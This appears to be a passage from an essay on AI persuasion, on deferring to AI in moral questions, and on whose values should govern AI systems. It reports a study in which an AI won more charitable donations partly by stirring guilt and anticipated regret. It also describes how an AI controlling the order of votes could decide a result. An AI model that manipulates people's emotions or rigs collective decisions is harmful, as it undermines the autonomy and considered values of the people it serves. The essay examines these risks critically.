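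The AI was also about three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity. Afterwards, people rated their conversation partners on seven ways of encouraging a donation, and the AI scored higher on every one. These included giving facts about what a donation would achieve, but also stirring emotions and making people expect to regret not giving. The ratings don't show which of these led people to donate.

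This matters because a change of mind can make a person's values more considered or less. Someone who already cares about sick children may donate after learning how much good ten pounds can do. She is acting on the same values with better information. Someone who donates because the AI made her feel guilty may later regret it. Both would count as successes in an experiment that measures only donations.

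The study is therefore strong evidence that AI can influence what people think and do, but much weaker evidence about its effect on their deeper values. Researchers could learn more by having the same AI argue for calm with one group and for ambition with another. If both groups shifted equally, the AI's persuasive skill would explain the change better than the merits of either temperament. Researchers could then show participants how the AI had persuaded them, present the best opposing case, and ask for their views again some months later. Until such tests exist, a government should not treat citizens' agreement after talking to an AI as proof of what they would want on reflection.

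### Should people defer to AI on moral questions?

If an AI system were reliably better than people at moral questions, ignoring it would harm those who suffer from human mistakes. Yudkowsky notes that within living memory Americans made black passengers ride at the back of the bus, and suggests that some practice we consider normal today may look just as bad to later generations. A system that could identify that practice now might prevent a great deal of suffering. People already accept advice they can't check from doctors and engineers, so it is hard to see why they should never accept such advice on ethics.

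But doctors and engineers have records that others can check. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 moral questions and agrees with thoughtful people on 950. The other 50 answers might be moral discoveries or mistakes, and the system's score would be the same either way. Deferring to the system could be worthwhile only on those 50, because people would have reached the other 950 answers on their own.

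Indirect tests could help a little. Researchers might train a system only on texts written before 1700 and see whether it condemns slavery more clearly than most writers of that time did. If it did, that would be some evidence that it can go beyond its sources, but the researchers would be grading it by today's values. People could also examine the system's arguments, although the persuasion experiments give them reason to be cautious about trusting an argument just because it is convincing.

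Letting even a reliable system decide raises another objection. Paul argues that advisers should not decide for someone whether to have a child, because she will be responsible for the decision and will have to raise the child. The philosopher Alison Hills argues more generally that people should aim to understand why an act is right. Someone who avoids cruelty only because a machine advised her to has behaved well, but she may not know what to do when the circumstances change. People who asked AI systems for every moral verdict might also lose the ability to judge the systems' answers, much as students who relied on a chatbot did worse at mathematics without it.

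The objection is strongest when people are choosing how to live their own lives. It is weaker when a mistake would hurt somebody else, because a victim gains little if the person who harmed her understood his own reasons. A hospital can sensibly pause an experiment after a credible warning that it is cruel, even if the doctors don't yet see why.

This supports something like Yudkowsky's rule that preventing an action should take less agreement than carrying one out. An AI system's moral warning could be enough to delay an irreversible programme while people investigate, but its recommendation should not be enough to start one. A false warning could, however, delay a useful medicine. Yudkowsky also thought that a person helping a friend should stop once the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are too unreliable and too fond of interfering. He made an exception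 for a superintelligence that could predict people's wishes far better. Nobody has shown that today's systems can do that, so the rule for friends seems to suit them better.

### Whose values count?

So far, we have treated the human partner as one person or a public that agrees. If the partner is a firm, an AI system that does exactly what the firm wants may serve the firm's owners at the expense of its customers. A state has a similar conflict of interest. A government choosing its citizens' temperament might prefer them to be calm because calm people are easier to govern, and an AI system that followed the government's instructions perfectly would help make them calm.

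Giving the decision to the public avoids some of this, but "what the public wants" may have no single meaning. Suppose three equal groups rank the options as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Calm | Ambitious | No change |
| B | Ambitious | No change | Calm |
| C | No change | Calm | Ambitious |

Two-thirds of voters prefer calm to ambition, two-thirds prefer ambition to no change, and two-thirds prefer no change to calm. If they first vote between ambition and no change, ambition wins and then loses to calm. If they first vote between calm and ambition, calm wins and then loses to no change. Whoever sets the order of the votes, whether an official or an AI system, can decide the result without changing anyone's mind.

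Yudkowsky held that the programmers of a powerful AI system deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He accepted that they would still have a large influence, because they choose the starting procedure. A company that decides whose approval to use in training has the same kind of influence.

The people with the most at stake in the choice of temperament can't vote, because they don't exist yet. A court or panel could represent them, but it would have to guess at preferences that the decision itself will create. A society could start more cautiously by offering adult volunteers a temporary change and asking what they think of it, during the change and after it wears off. Because they would have lived with the new temperament and then returned to the old one, their testimony would be better than that of people who had changed permanently. But if they praised calm while they were calm and ambition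 once they were ambitious again, citizens would still have to decide which answer should count.
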